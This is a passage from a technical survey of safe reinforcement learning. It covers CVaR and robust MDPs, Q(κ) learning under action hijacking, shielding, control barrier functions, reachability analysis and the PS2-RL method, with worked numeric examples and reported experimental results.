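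### The link between CVaR and robustness

Conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of runs, seems to address a different problem, because it assumes that the probabilities are known. But it has an exact robust interpretation. If the cost $Z$ takes the value $z$ with probability $p(z)$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_q[Z] \quad \text{where} \quad q(z) \le \frac{p(z)}{\alpha} \ \text{ for every } z.$$

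CVaR is therefore the highest average cost under any distribution $q$ that multiplies each probability by at most $1/\alpha$. In the example with a failure cost of 100, the robust rule allows the failure probability to triple from 0.02 to 0.06, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1/3$. The worst third of runs then includes all the failures, so its average cost is $\frac{0.02 \times 100}{1/3} = 6$, the same as the robust value. Guarding against a wrong model can thus lead a designer to the same action, for the same reason, as guarding against bad luck.

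Over a run of many steps, the product of the multipliers at the individual steps can be at most $1/\alpha$, so a large distortion early on leaves less room for distortion later. The best action under CVaR can therefore depend on what has already happened. If the full factor of $1/\alpha$ is available at every step, the problem becomes rectangular and more pessimistic. In Rigter's two-step example, a total factor of 2 gives the whole-run value of 3. Doubling at both steps can raise the probability of the worst outcome from a quarter to 1, which gives a value of 4.

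Exponential utility has a robust interpretation too. García and Fernández cite proofs of this by Osogami and by Moldovan and Abbeel. A penalty replaces the hard limit on the distortion and grows as the distorted probabilities move away from the estimates. With $\beta = 0.01$, the risky action in the example has an exponential-utility cost of about 3.4. The distorted failure probability is about 5.3%, which gives an average cost of 5.3, and subtracting a distortion penalty of about 1.9 gives 3.4.

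### The κ-operator

Uncertainty sets give little information about where the uncertainty comes from. A more specific model suits a controller that occasionally loses control, for example because a component fails or an intruder sends false commands. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this problem in *Learning robust policies when losing control* (2018). They were motivated by the smart grid, where attackers can get in through the communication channels that controllers need to coordinate.

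Klima and Kaisers developed the idea into what they call the κ-operator. Suppose that at each step an adversary seizes control with probability $\kappa$ and takes the action that is worst for the learner. The new algorithm, Q(κ), changes the Q-learning update to

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma\big((1-\kappa)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \kappa \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\big) - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

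At $\kappa = 0$ this is ordinary Q-learning. With a larger $\kappa$, the minimum gives weight to the fatal step beside the cliff, which Q-learning's maximum leaves out.

Consider a walker choosing between two squares. Beside the cliff, its best action is worth −10 and its worst −110. Further away, the best is worth −12 and the worst −14. The values of the two squares are

$$-10(1-\kappa) - 110\kappa = -10 - 100\kappa \qquad \text{and} \qquad -12(1-\kappa) - 14\kappa = -12 - 2\kappa.$$

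The two squares have equal value when $98\kappa = 2$, so the safer square is better once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.02. The square by the cliff is worth −11 against the safer square's −12.02 at $\kappa = 0.01$, but −20 against −12.2 at $\kappa = 0.1$.

The learner never needs to experience an attack, because the imagined attacker uses the learner's own actions, whose values the learner already estimates. Its safety margin, unlike SARSA's, doesn't depend on random exploration, so it remains if the developer gradually turns exploration off.

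But the learner does need to know what its worst actions lead to. If the Q-table starts at zero and every move has a negative reward, a step over the cliff that the walker has never tried still has a value of 0. This is higher than the values of the actions it has tried, so the minimum over actions doesn't select it. So although Q(κ) can prepare for attacks without experiencing one, the walker usually has to fall off the cliff during training. This makes Q(κ) suitable only for training in a simulator, unless the learner gets its knowledge of dangerous actions from elsewhere.

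The general form of the operator allows any set $C$ of possible controllers. If controller $\sigma$ is in charge with probability $p(\sigma \mid s)$ and picks action $a$ with probability $\sigma(s,a)$, the value of a state is

$$V^\kappa(s) = \sum_{\sigma \in C} p(\sigma \mid s) \sum_a \sigma(s,a)\,Q(s,a).$$

This can represent a motor that sometimes moves at random, or an attack that is more likely in some states than in others. Klima and Kaisers also apply the operator to Expected SARSA, a less noisy version of SARSA that replaces the value of the next action with the average value under the current policy. Expected SARSA(κ) weights this average by $1-\kappa$ and the minimum by $\kappa$.

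Gaskett proposed the Q(κ) formula in 2003 under the name β-pessimistic Q-learning, as a compromise between optimism and Heger's criterion. García and Fernández report that in Gaskett's tests, a weight of 0.5 on the minimum made the learner as pessimistic as $\hat Q$-learning, although it sometimes reached the goal, which $\hat Q$-learning did not. Designers can choose the weight by treating it as the probability of losing control.

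### A special case of the robust MDP

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) studied the same kind of attack and proved that the problem is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set. The intended action is carried out with probability $1-\kappa$, and otherwise the worst available action replaces it. A walker in the second row can therefore slip one square towards the cliff but cannot land in the water in a single step.

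They also proved that some optimal policy is deterministic. This is unusual for a contest between two opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always plays rock soon loses. Here, only one side acts at a time, and the adversary replaces the learner's action instead of having to guess it, so the learner gains nothing by being unpredictable.

In a second model, the adversary disturbs every action, and the system carries out the mixture $(1-\kappa)a + \kappa \bar a$ of the learner's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$. Tessler and colleagues compare this to a constant force, such as the effect of a robot being heavier than expected, and an occasional takeover to a sudden push. They proved that the best policy may have to be random in this second model, where the learner and the adversary act at the same time.

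To solve the takeover model, they alternate between finding the learner's best policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary by one step. They prove that the values converge to the optimum. Their method must solve a full MDP in every round, which Q(κ) avoids by learning from individual steps. They also extended their method to neural networks for simulated robots.

### Two controllers

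Klima and Kaisers extend Q(κ) to two agents that steer one robot together, one vertically and the other horizontally. The agents share a reward and a table of Q-values for their joint actions. At most one of them is under attack at any step, each with probability $\kappa/2$:

$$V^\kappa(s) = (1-\kappa)\max_{a_1}\max_{a_2} Q(s,a_1,a_2) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\min_{a_1}\max_{a_2} Q(s,a_1,a_2) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\min_{a_2}\max_{a_1} Q(s,a_1,a_2)$$

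They describe the attacker as moving last, but the 2019 formula lets the healthy agent choose its best response to the hijacked one. The 2018 formula fits the description better because the healthy agent keeps to the action it had planned before the attack. The 2018 formula is also more cautious, since its value is never higher than the 2019 formula's. A robot whose healthy controller can't react within the same time step should use the 2018 formula.

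*Towards learning to best respond when losing control* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2018) also considers agents that cannot communicate. Each agent keeps its own Q-values and assumes that its partner will take whichever action that partner has taken most often. Because the agent doesn't know its partner's Q-values, it prepares only for attacks on itself. The paper also describes how to reweight the learner's experience to learn a separate Q-function for an attacker with its own goals, but the experiments use only attackers that minimise the learner's return.

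### Why the estimates converge

The main convergence proof covers a fixed $\kappa$. It depends on the fact that the κ-operator is a non-expansion, which means that it never magnifies the difference between two sets of estimates. If no Q-value in one table differs from its counterpart in another by more than $d$, then the highest values in a given state differ by at most $d$, and so do the lowest. For the weighted average of the two,

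$$\big|V^\kappa_1(s) - V^\kappa_2(s)\big| \le (1-\kappa)\,d + \kappa\,d = d.$$

The update then multiplies this difference by the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 10 shrinks to at most 9 after one full round of exact updates, to at most 8.1 after two, and approaches zero with further rounds. The update therefore leaves exactly one set of Q-values unchanged, the robust values $Q^*_\kappa$.

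Because a learner works with random samples instead of exact updates, Klima and Kaisers prove convergence using a theorem by Szepesvári and Littman on generalised MDPs, which allow operators other than the maximum. The theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1 if the states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed. The proof also covers Expected SARSA(κ) with a constant rate of exploration, but it is an open question whether the algorithm converges when exploration shrinks over time.

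The same reasoning applies to the two-agent formula of 2019, which combines maxima and minima, but not to the 2018 formula. Suppose two joint actions are almost equally good, but one leads to disaster if an attacker changes half of it. A tiny change in the Q-values can then switch the planned action from one to the other, which makes the value under attack jump.

The other convergence result concerns an attack probability that goes to zero during training. Q(κ) then converges to the ordinary optimal values $Q^*$. The proof splits the error into the usual Q-learning error, which shrinks, and an extra term of at most

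$$\gamma\,\kappa\,\max_s \big|\min_a Q(s,a) - \max_a Q(s,a)\big|.$$

With a gap of 100 points between the best and worst actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the extra term is at most 0.99 per update, and it shrinks to zero as $\kappa$ does. For Expected SARSA(κ), exploration must also fade out, but slowly enough that the agent still tries every action infinitely often. The result mainly shows that the method is consistent with ordinary Q-learning, since a policy trained this way has no protection against attacks in the end.

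Neither result limits the probability of failure. Q(κ) maximises the average return under attack, so the penalty for failure still determines how much risk the learner will take for extra reward. The proofs also don't cover the published experiments with the 2019 algorithm, because those experiments used no discounting and the attack tests used a constant learning rate.

### Experiments with cliffs and puddles

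In their main experiments, Klima and Kaisers trained each algorithm for 100,000 episodes without attacks and then tested it for 50,000 episodes with attacks. The probability of attack ranged from 0.001 to 0.2 per step, and they always set $\kappa$ equal to it. All the algorithms explored at random 10% of the time during training.

On the cliff grid, the κ-methods did well, but for some attack probabilities they were no better than SARSA or Expected SARSA. Klima and Kaisers attribute this to the small number of safe, high-reward routes. SARSA and Expected SARSA also get a safety margin from exploration.

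The second test used the two-agent robot in a grid with puddles. The robot lost 1 point for each move and 100 for entering a puddle, which also sent it back to the start. This grid has more routes of differing length and safety, and Q(κ) had the highest return at every attack probability. Even at an attack probability of 0.001, it chose a route that was safer than Q-learning's and not longer.

The learned routes became longer as $\kappa$ rose, as they also had in the 2018 experiment on a larger grid:

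| κ | Route length, 6×6 grid (2019) | Route length, 10×10 grid (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.3 | not reported | 16 |

Another experiment measured performance during training, with $\kappa = 0.1$. The κ-methods had better returns over the first 100 episodes, particularly when there were attacks. Over 100,000 episodes they beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA. These averages include falls during exploration, so a cautious policy has an advantage even without an attacker.

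Higher returns did not always mean fewer failures. On the 10×10 grid, Klima and colleagues trained for 50,000 episodes with a puddle penalty of 1,000. At an attack probability of 0.001, Q(κ) stepped into puddles more often than some of the baselines, although its return was higher. They interpret this as the algorithm avoiding needlessly safe routes when attacks are very rare.

Each agent comes under attack with probability 0.0005, so the robot loses 0.5 points on average by entering a square where one hijacked agent could steer it into a puddle. It loses 1 point by making a detour of one move, so the algorithm maximizes its expected reward by accepting the risk. If the puddle stood for an explosion, however, the designer would need a higher penalty or a separate limit on risk.

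### When the attack model is wrong

The κ-operator assumes that the designer knows how likely an attack is and what form it takes. To test what happens when the assumed probability is wrong, Klima and Kaisers trained with $\kappa = 0.1$ and varied the true attack probability from 0.025 to 0.2. The κ-methods still beat the baselines in most cases on the puddle grid, but on the cliff grid they performed about as well as SARSA.

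The 2018 tests covered a wider range and showed the method's limits more clearly. With $\kappa = 0.01$, Q(κ) had the best return for attack probabilities up to 0.05, and with $\kappa = 0.1$ it was best at 0.1 and 0.2. Klima and colleagues found the same pattern on the 6×6 grid after 200,000 training episodes with communicating agents. When the agents couldn't communicate, Q(κ) with $\kappa = 0.01$ performed about as well as plain Expected SARSA. The method tolerates a $\kappa$ that differs from the true value by a factor of a few, but an error of a factor of ten or more can remove its advantage.

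Setting $\kappa$ too low can do more harm than setting it too high. In the earlier choice between two squares, suppose the designer sets $\kappa$ to 0.01 but attacks happen with probability 0.1. The walker chooses the cliff edge and loses 7.8 points compared with the safer square. If the designer sets $\kappa$ to 0.1 and the true probability is 0.001, the walker takes the safer square and loses only 1.9 points. Where failure is serious, it is better to guess too high, though Gaskett's results at 0.5 show that too much pessimism can stop a learner from reaching its goal.

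Assuming the wrong kind of attack may be more serious than assuming the wrong probability. In the tests, each step is hijacked independently, so at $\kappa = 0.01$ three hijacked steps in a row have a probability of one in a million. But some faults, such as a jammed valve, persist. If one step in a hundred starts a fault that lasts at least three steps, a walker three rows from the cliff is in far more danger than Q(κ) estimates. To represent lasting faults, the state would have to include who is in control, which would double the size of the table.

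A human attacker can also choose when to strike. Over a crossing of 12 steps, an attack probability of $\kappa = 0.01$ per step gives about 0.12 attacks on average. An attacker with the same average who attacks only on the most exposed square strikes there with probability 0.12 instead of 0.01. The general formula allows the attack probability to depend on the state, but Klima and colleagues used the same value everywhere in their experiments and left strategic timing to future work.

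Finally, the assumed attacker can only choose from the actions available to the learner. This assumption suits hijacked software, and *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends it to patients who refuse or forget the medication that an algorithm recommends. The assumption does not cover a gust too strong for the drone's motors, or a floor that has become slippery.

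### Later algorithms

The convergence proofs for Q(κ) don't show how long training takes. Liu and colleagues worked this out for tasks with a fixed number of steps, $H$. Their algorithm, ARRLC, solves the same equation with its maximum and minimum. It keeps an optimistic estimate of each value to find promising actions and a pessimistic one to find the most damaging attacks.

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, ARRLC needs on the order of $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, to come within a small $\epsilon$ of the best robust return. No algorithm can do substantially better even without attacks, so protection against this kind of attack adds almost nothing to the data the theory requires. That requirement is still large. For a 4×12 cliff grid with four actions, episodes of 100 steps, at most 1 point earned per step and an error of 1 point, it is 192 million episodes before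 constants and logarithms. Liu and colleagues also analyse a simpler version that does not build a model of the environment, and its bound is higher by a factor of $H^2$, which is 10,000 here.

The two estimates also certify the policy's return, though not its risk of failure. With high probability, the return under attack is above the pessimistic estimate, and the gap between the estimates limits how far the policy is from the best one. An engineer can use this gap to decide when to stop training, which Q(κ) does not offer.

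In simulations of a cliff grid and a pole balanced on a cart, ARRLC earned much more reward under attack than a similar unprotected algorithm. It also converged faster than the method of Klima and Kaisers. But ARRLC carries out simulated attacks throughout training, while Q(κ) only calculates their effects, so ARRLC depends even more on a simulator in which failures do no harm.

A broad uncertainty set can include implausible models, such as one in which wind carries the walker from any square straight to the worst place on the grid. The danger is then the same everywhere, so the walker has no reason to keep away from the cliff. Hwang and Hong (2023) excluded some such models from existing sets and proved that their algorithm, ARQ-Learning, converges as fast as standard Q-learning while ensuring better robustness.

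Recent algorithms also learn risk measures directly, which amounts to robust learning because of the link described earlier. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) develops a form of Q-learning for exponential-utility criteria without discounting, so a failure late in a run counts as much as an early one. *Reinforcement Learning With Markov Risk Measures And Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczynski and Zhang, 2026) proves a bound on regret, the total return lost while learning, for a method that applies a risk measure to small batches of $N$ samples. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the bound grows with $H^2 N^H \sqrt{K}$. Even with batches of two and runs of 20 steps, the factor $N^H$ exceeds a million, so the guarantee is informative only for very short tasks.

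## Proofs that confine the learner to safe actions

Penalties, risk limits and imagined attackers discourage dangerous actions, but the learner can still take them, and during training it usually does. If engineers know enough about how a system behaves, they can work out in advance which actions are safe and prevent the learner from taking any others. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call methods "provably safe" if they guarantee safety during both training and operation. Their literature search returned 620 papers, of which 47 met this standard.

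### Computing a shield

To compute a shield, engineers need a precise safety requirement and a model of the environment, though the model can leave out anything that does not affect safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) treats the computation as a game in which the controller picks actions and the environment picks what happens next. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) calls a state safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps the run within safe states whatever the environment does.

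A program can find the safe states by elimination. It starts with every state that is not a failure and deletes those in which every action could lead outside the remaining set. Each deletion can leave other states without a safe action, so the program repeats this step until there are no more states to delete. In each remaining state, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to stay in the set.

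Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall. At each step the controller can change the speed by at most 1, and the cart then moves as many squares as its new speed. It crashes if it moves further than the distance left. The first pass deletes the state with distance 0 and speed 2, because even after braking the cart still moves one square. The second pass deletes the state with distance 2 and speed 3, because braking leads to the state just deleted and the other two actions cause a crash. The program ends with a rule for each speed. At speed 3, the cart cannot avoid a crash if it has fewer than 3 squares left. With 3 to 5 squares the shield allows only braking, with 6 to 9 it also allows a steady speed, and with 10 or more it allows all three actions.

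Some requirements depend on past events, such as a rule that a valve must stay closed for three steps after an alarm. To handle this rule, the designer adds a small automaton to the state to count the steps since the alarm. Krasowski and colleagues consider this approach practical only for small discrete problems, because the computation needed to build the automaton in advance grows exponentially. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gives an example in which the combined game had 602 states.

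The proof holds only for behaviour that the model allows. If the environment does something the model rules out, the 2017 construction counts this as a win for the controller. On a slippery floor where a moving cart can slide one extra square per step, a cart at speed 3 needs 5 squares to stop, but a shield computed for a dry floor could leave it only 3. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that covers every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, and sensor readings accurate to within a known error. They note that engineers often weaken the safety requirement so that harm caused by others does not count, as when another driver hits a parked car.

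A model that allows for every possible disturbance can leave the shield with no actions to allow. On the cliff grid with unlimited gusts, for example, no state is safe. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces certainty with a limit on risk. It trains a backup policy to minimise the probability of failure, alongside the policy for the task. The shield allows an action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a small limit for that step. With a total limit of 1% over 100 steps, the limit per step is 0.01%. If the transition probabilities are known, the guarantee on total risk holds from the start of training. Other versions learn these probabilities or the risk from experience.

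### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

Krasowski and colleagues classify provably safe methods by how they change the learner's actions. With masking, the learner can choose only from the safe actions. With replacement, it can propose any action, and the shield substitutes a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller if the proposal is unsafe. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal $a$:

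$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

Suppose a robot can steer between −30 and 30 degrees, only angles from −10 to 10 are safe, and the learner proposes 24. Projection changes the angle to 10, the nearest safe one. Random replacement picks a random angle from −10 to 10, and a failsafe controller might steer straight ahead.

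If the robot had only a few possible actions, a mask would remove the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues scale the full range down to fit the safe one. If the safe range is a third as wide, a proposed angle of 24 becomes 8, and an angle of 6 becomes 2 even though it was already safe. The safe range must also have the same centre as the full one. If the full range is centred on 0 and angles from −5 to 25 are safe, the learner can use only those from −5 to 5.

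The choice of method affects what the learner finds out about danger. On the cliff grid, SARSA learned to take the detour because it sometimes fell off the edge while exploring. With a mask that removes the fatal step, it never falls, so it has no reason to stay away from the edge. A policy trained this way may have no safety margin if someone later removes the mask.

### The provably-safe benchmark

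Krasowski and colleagues tested all three approaches on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. For each system, they computed a set of states in which some action keeps the system inside the set despite any disturbance up to a fixed size. They trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, counting the discrete and continuous versions of one algorithm separately.

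The unshielded learners violated the safety requirement during training, even after their performance had levelled off. The shielded learners never violated it, consistent with the proof, which applies when the simulated disturbances stay within their limits. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward of the three approaches and relied least on its safety mechanism.

Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation used for projection without a solution, so it needed a fallback. Projection also replaced unsafe actions with ones at the edge of the safe range, which often left few safe actions at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a developer already has a suitable barrier function or predictive controller.

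Projection can also make learning harder. In the steering example, proposals of 12 and 30 degrees both become 10 degrees and earn the same reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that this effect, called action aliasing, can harm training. In the benchmark, penalizing each unsafe proposal gave the best results with both replacement and projection. With this penalty, the average reward was even higher than without a shield.

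Another remedy is to train the learner on the action the system carried out instead of the one the learner proposed. This helped with projection but made replacement worse. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more than projection does, so the data no longer resembles what the policy would have done. One of the algorithms, PPO, assumes that its data comes from the current policy.

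The ranking may not hold elsewhere, because both tasks involve keeping a fairly simple system stable. A valid shield must block every unsafe action, but it may block some safe ones too. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that an overly cautious shield could leave a car standing at the roadside forever.

### Barrier functions

A program cannot check states one by one when levels, speeds and angles vary continuously. A barrier function $h(x)$ describes the safe set with a formula instead. It is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard condition for systems that change at the rate $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control input:

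$$\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ \ge\ 0$$

The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero at the boundary and increases with $h$. It is often $h$ multiplied by a constant called the gain. The system may therefore approach the boundary quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer.

Suppose a tank overflows above level 10, the inflow is 2, and a pump removes water at rate $u$. With $h = 10 - x$, the margin changes at rate $u - 2$. At a gain of 0.5, the condition is

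$$(u-2) + 0.5\,(10-x) \ \ge\ 0.$$

Up to level 6, the condition allows any outflow. At level 9, the outflow must be at least 1.5, so the water can still rise by 0.5 per unit of time. The required outflow increases with the water level and reaches 2 at level 10, so the tank never overflows.

A smaller gain makes the filter more conservative. With a gain of 0.1, the pump has to remove 1.9 at level 9, and at least 1 even when the tank is empty. A gain of 2 requires no pumping at level 9, so a controller that updates only once per unit of time can leave the pump off there, and the level will reach 11 before the next decision. The continuous-time guarantee therefore applies to a digital controller only if it updates often enough.

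Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, use a version of the condition for discrete steps:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

Here the margin can shrink by at most a fraction $\alpha$ in one step. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and steps of one time unit, the tank at level 9 again needs an outflow of at least 1.5.

The continuous-time condition is linear in the action, so a computer can quickly find the closest action that satisfies it. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend the condition to systems with bounded disturbances. If the tank's inflow may be up to 0.3 higher than expected, the condition uses an inflow of 2.3 and requires an outflow of 1.8 at level 9. Their implementation gives the disturbance a range in each state dimension and accounts for every combination of extremes,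 which makes 1,024 combinations for ten dimensions. They estimate the ranges from data, so the safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of these estimates.

### A barrier that was never valid

If the pump can remove at most 1.8, it can still supply the 1.5 required at level 9. Above level 9.6, the condition requires more than 1.8, so no available action satisfies it.

But if the inflow stays at 2, overflow is unavoidable well before the water reaches level 9.6. The water rises by at least 0.2 per unit of time whatever the controller does, so a tank at level 9 overflows within 5 units of time and an empty one within 50. A valid barrier needs an available action that satisfies the condition at every state in the safe set, so the function $10 - x$ was never a valid barrier for this pump. The filter gives no warning of this at lower levels.

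A valid barrier exists if the inflow is a surge of limited duration. Let $\tau$ be the time until the surge ends and the inflow stops. Even at full pumping, the level will rise by $0.2\tau$, so the remaining margin is

$$h = 10 - x - 0.2\,\tau.$$

This margin changes at rate $u - 1.8$, so at the boundary the condition requires an outflow of at least 1.8, which is the pump's maximum. At level 9 with 3 time units left, $h$ is 0.4 and the outflow must be at least 1.6. At the same level with 10 time units left, $h$ is −1 and an overflow is unavoidable.

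Many implementations let the filter relax the condition, subject to a large penalty, when no action satisfies it. Emam and colleagues do this when a violation is inevitable, and Narava and colleagues use a similar rule. The filter then keeps the pump running at full power instead of returning no action, but the proof of safety no longer applies.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists such infeasible conditions and deadlock among the open problems. A robot heading straight for a pillar can deadlock if stopping is the safe action closest to driving on. The filter then holds the robot in front of the pillar, although it could have driven around.

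### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates the safe set, so the designer does not have to guess a barrier. It starts with a margin $g(s)$, such as the space left in the tank, which is negative in failure states. The value of a state is the lowest margin that will ever occur if the controller does its best and the disturbance $d$ does its worst:

$$V(s) = \min\big\{g(s),\ \max_a \min_d V(s')\big\}$$

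The safe set contains the states where $V(s) \ge 0$. With the weak pump and an endless inflow of 2, $V$ is negative at every level, so computing $V$ exposes the problem that the simple barrier did not detect.

This equation is hard to use for learning because errors in the value of $s'$ can carry over in full to the value of $s$. Rao and colleagues use a discounted version from earlier work, which shrinks errors at every update. Without randomness, it is

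$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\big\{g(s),\ \max_a \min_d V(s')\big\}.$$

As with risk, discounting makes distant failures count for less. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure in $k$ steps and −1 from then on. The state's value is $1 - 2\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this becomes positive once $k$ reaches 69, so the calculation labels the state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. The calculated boundary between safe and unsafe states becomes exact only as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

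Computing $V$ on a grid also becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 100 points per variable, a system with four variables needs 100 million grid points, and one with ten needs $10^{20}$. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables. Other methods track whole sets of reachable states and scale better, but they can represent only sets with certain shapes.

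A filter based on $V$ can wait until the learner reaches the boundary before intervening. In a tank with a strong pump, it could do nothing until level 10 and then suddenly require an outflow of 2. The barrier condition with a gain of 0.5 would require an outflow of 1 at level 8 and 1.5 at level 9. Rao and colleagues criticise sudden takeovers because they make the system jerk back and forth when the task policy keeps pushing towards the boundary.

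### PS2-RL and learned backup policies

Yun and colleagues developed PS2-RL to get a large safe set without computing it in advance. Their method starts from a small base set around an equilibrium, in which a simple controller provably keeps the system. Outside this set, a learned backup policy steers the system back. A state is safe if the backup policy reaches the base set $\mathcal B$ within a time $T$ and stays in the permitted region $\mathcal S$ on the way:

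$$\mathcal C_T = \{x : \Phi(x,t) \in \mathcal S \text{ for all } t \in [0,T],\ \ \Phi(x,T) \in \mathcal B\}$$

Here $\Phi(x,t)$ is the state the system reaches from $x$ after following the backup policy for time $t$. The program simulates this manoeuvre from the current state whenever it checks an action. The learned backup policy needs no safety proof of its own. If it is bad at recovering, fewer states pass the test and the task policy has fewer actions to choose from, but the guarantee still holds.

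In the first phase, the backup policy receives a reward of $\beta^N$ for reaching the base set safely after $N$ steps, and nothing if it fails. At $\beta = 0.99$, the reward is 0.90 for arriving after 10 steps and 0.61 for arriving after 50. Training therefore favours quick recoveries, which let the policy reach the base set in time from more states.

The second phase trains the task policy with a projection layer at its output. The layer calculates how a proposed action would change the margins along the simulated recovery. It then selects the closest action that satisfies a barrier condition at each checkpoint and at the end of the recovery. The backup policy's action satisfies these conditions even when the motors have limited power, so the projection always has a solution.

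The training algorithm can calculate how changes to the policy affect the action the layer outputs. Emam and colleagues had built a similar layer for their barrier functions. They argued that a learner that ignores the filter treats the filter's corrections as part of the environment, and that large corrections near unsafe states then make learning difficult.

Yun and colleagues prove that the layer keeps any task policy safe, even an untrained one, if the system starts in $\mathcal C_T$. If both phases reach their optimum, the resulting policy also has the highest return of all policies that satisfy the layer's conditions. A safe policy that this backup policy cannot certify may have a higher return.

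The main test used a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables for position, velocity and orientation. It had to follow a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 metres while staying below a 3-metre ceiling, so some tracking error was unavoidable. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Position error (m) | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
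| Low penalty for violations | 1.00 | 47.3% |
| High penalty for violations | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| Lagrangian method (SAC-Lag) | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) | 10.62 | 70.0% |
| Barrier-function filter | 3.71 | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 1.99 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup policy | 1.34 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup policy | 0.59 | 100% |

The learned backup policy had less than half the error of the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, it could recover from 69.3% of the relevant states, compared with 35.5% for the hand-designed policy. The barrier-function filter did poorly partly because its condition could adjust only thrust, not rotation.

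The high penalty also did well without a filter. Its worst violation was 4 millimetres, and its error was lower than that of every provably safe method except PS2-RL with the learned backup policy. A guarantee is therefore most justified where even one violation in a thousand flights would be unacceptable.

A second experiment, in which a simple vehicle had to stay in its lane, showed how much a guarantee depends on its assumptions. When the controller acted at discrete time steps, model predictive shielding, which also relies on a backup policy, was safe in only 97.8% of episodes, while PS2-RL was safe in all of them. In a separate test with a longer recovery time, PS2-RL's safe set covered about 98% of the largest possible safe set, on a cross-section where reachability analysis could calculate the largest set.

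Training the quadrotor policy with the projection layer improved its tracking but left it unable to fly safely without the layer. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer after training, no episode was safe. Using the layer only as a filter after training kept every episode safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when the policy was trained with it.

Narava and colleagues try to reduce this dependence by training a second network to reproduce the filter's past corrections, so the filter has less to correct. Emam and colleagues had criticised an earlier method that used such a network, because a poor imitation can interfere with learning. A simpler way to reduce interventions is to penalise the learner for proposing unsafe actions, as Krasowski and colleagues do in their benchmark.

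PS2-RL scales much better than a grid. Adding two walls to the ceiling constraint raised the number of conditions from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds. The policy remained safe in every test episode.

The proof assumes that the dynamics are known exactly and have no random disturbances. If the simulated recovery peaks at 2.98 metres, a gust that lifts the real drone by another 5 centimetres would take it through the ceiling. Yun and colleagues do not address uncertain dynamics, constraints based on camera images or tests on hardware, which they leave to future work.

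### A joint value for reward and safety

Rao and colleagues build safety into the values that the policy maximises, so the finished policy needs no separate filter. Their learner keeps one estimate, $Q_{\text{safe}}$, of the lowest future margin under its current policy, and a second estimate, $Q$, that combines safety with reward. The joint Bellman operator updates the second estimate as follows:

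$$Q(s,a,d) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\min\{r,g\} + \gamma\min\big\{r + \mathbb E[\max_{a'}\min_{d'} Q(s',a',d')],\ Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a,d)\big\}$$

The second minimum caps the task value at the safety value. Suppose one action has a task value of 50 and a safety value of −3, and another has a task value of 20 and a safety value of 40. With $\gamma$ close to 1, their joint values are about −3 and 20, so the learner picks the second, safe action.

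The cap can also hide differences between safe actions. If two actions have task values of 20 and 30 but both have a safety value of 10, they look equally good. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by a large factor $K$. Their proof requires it to be at least

$$K^* = \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

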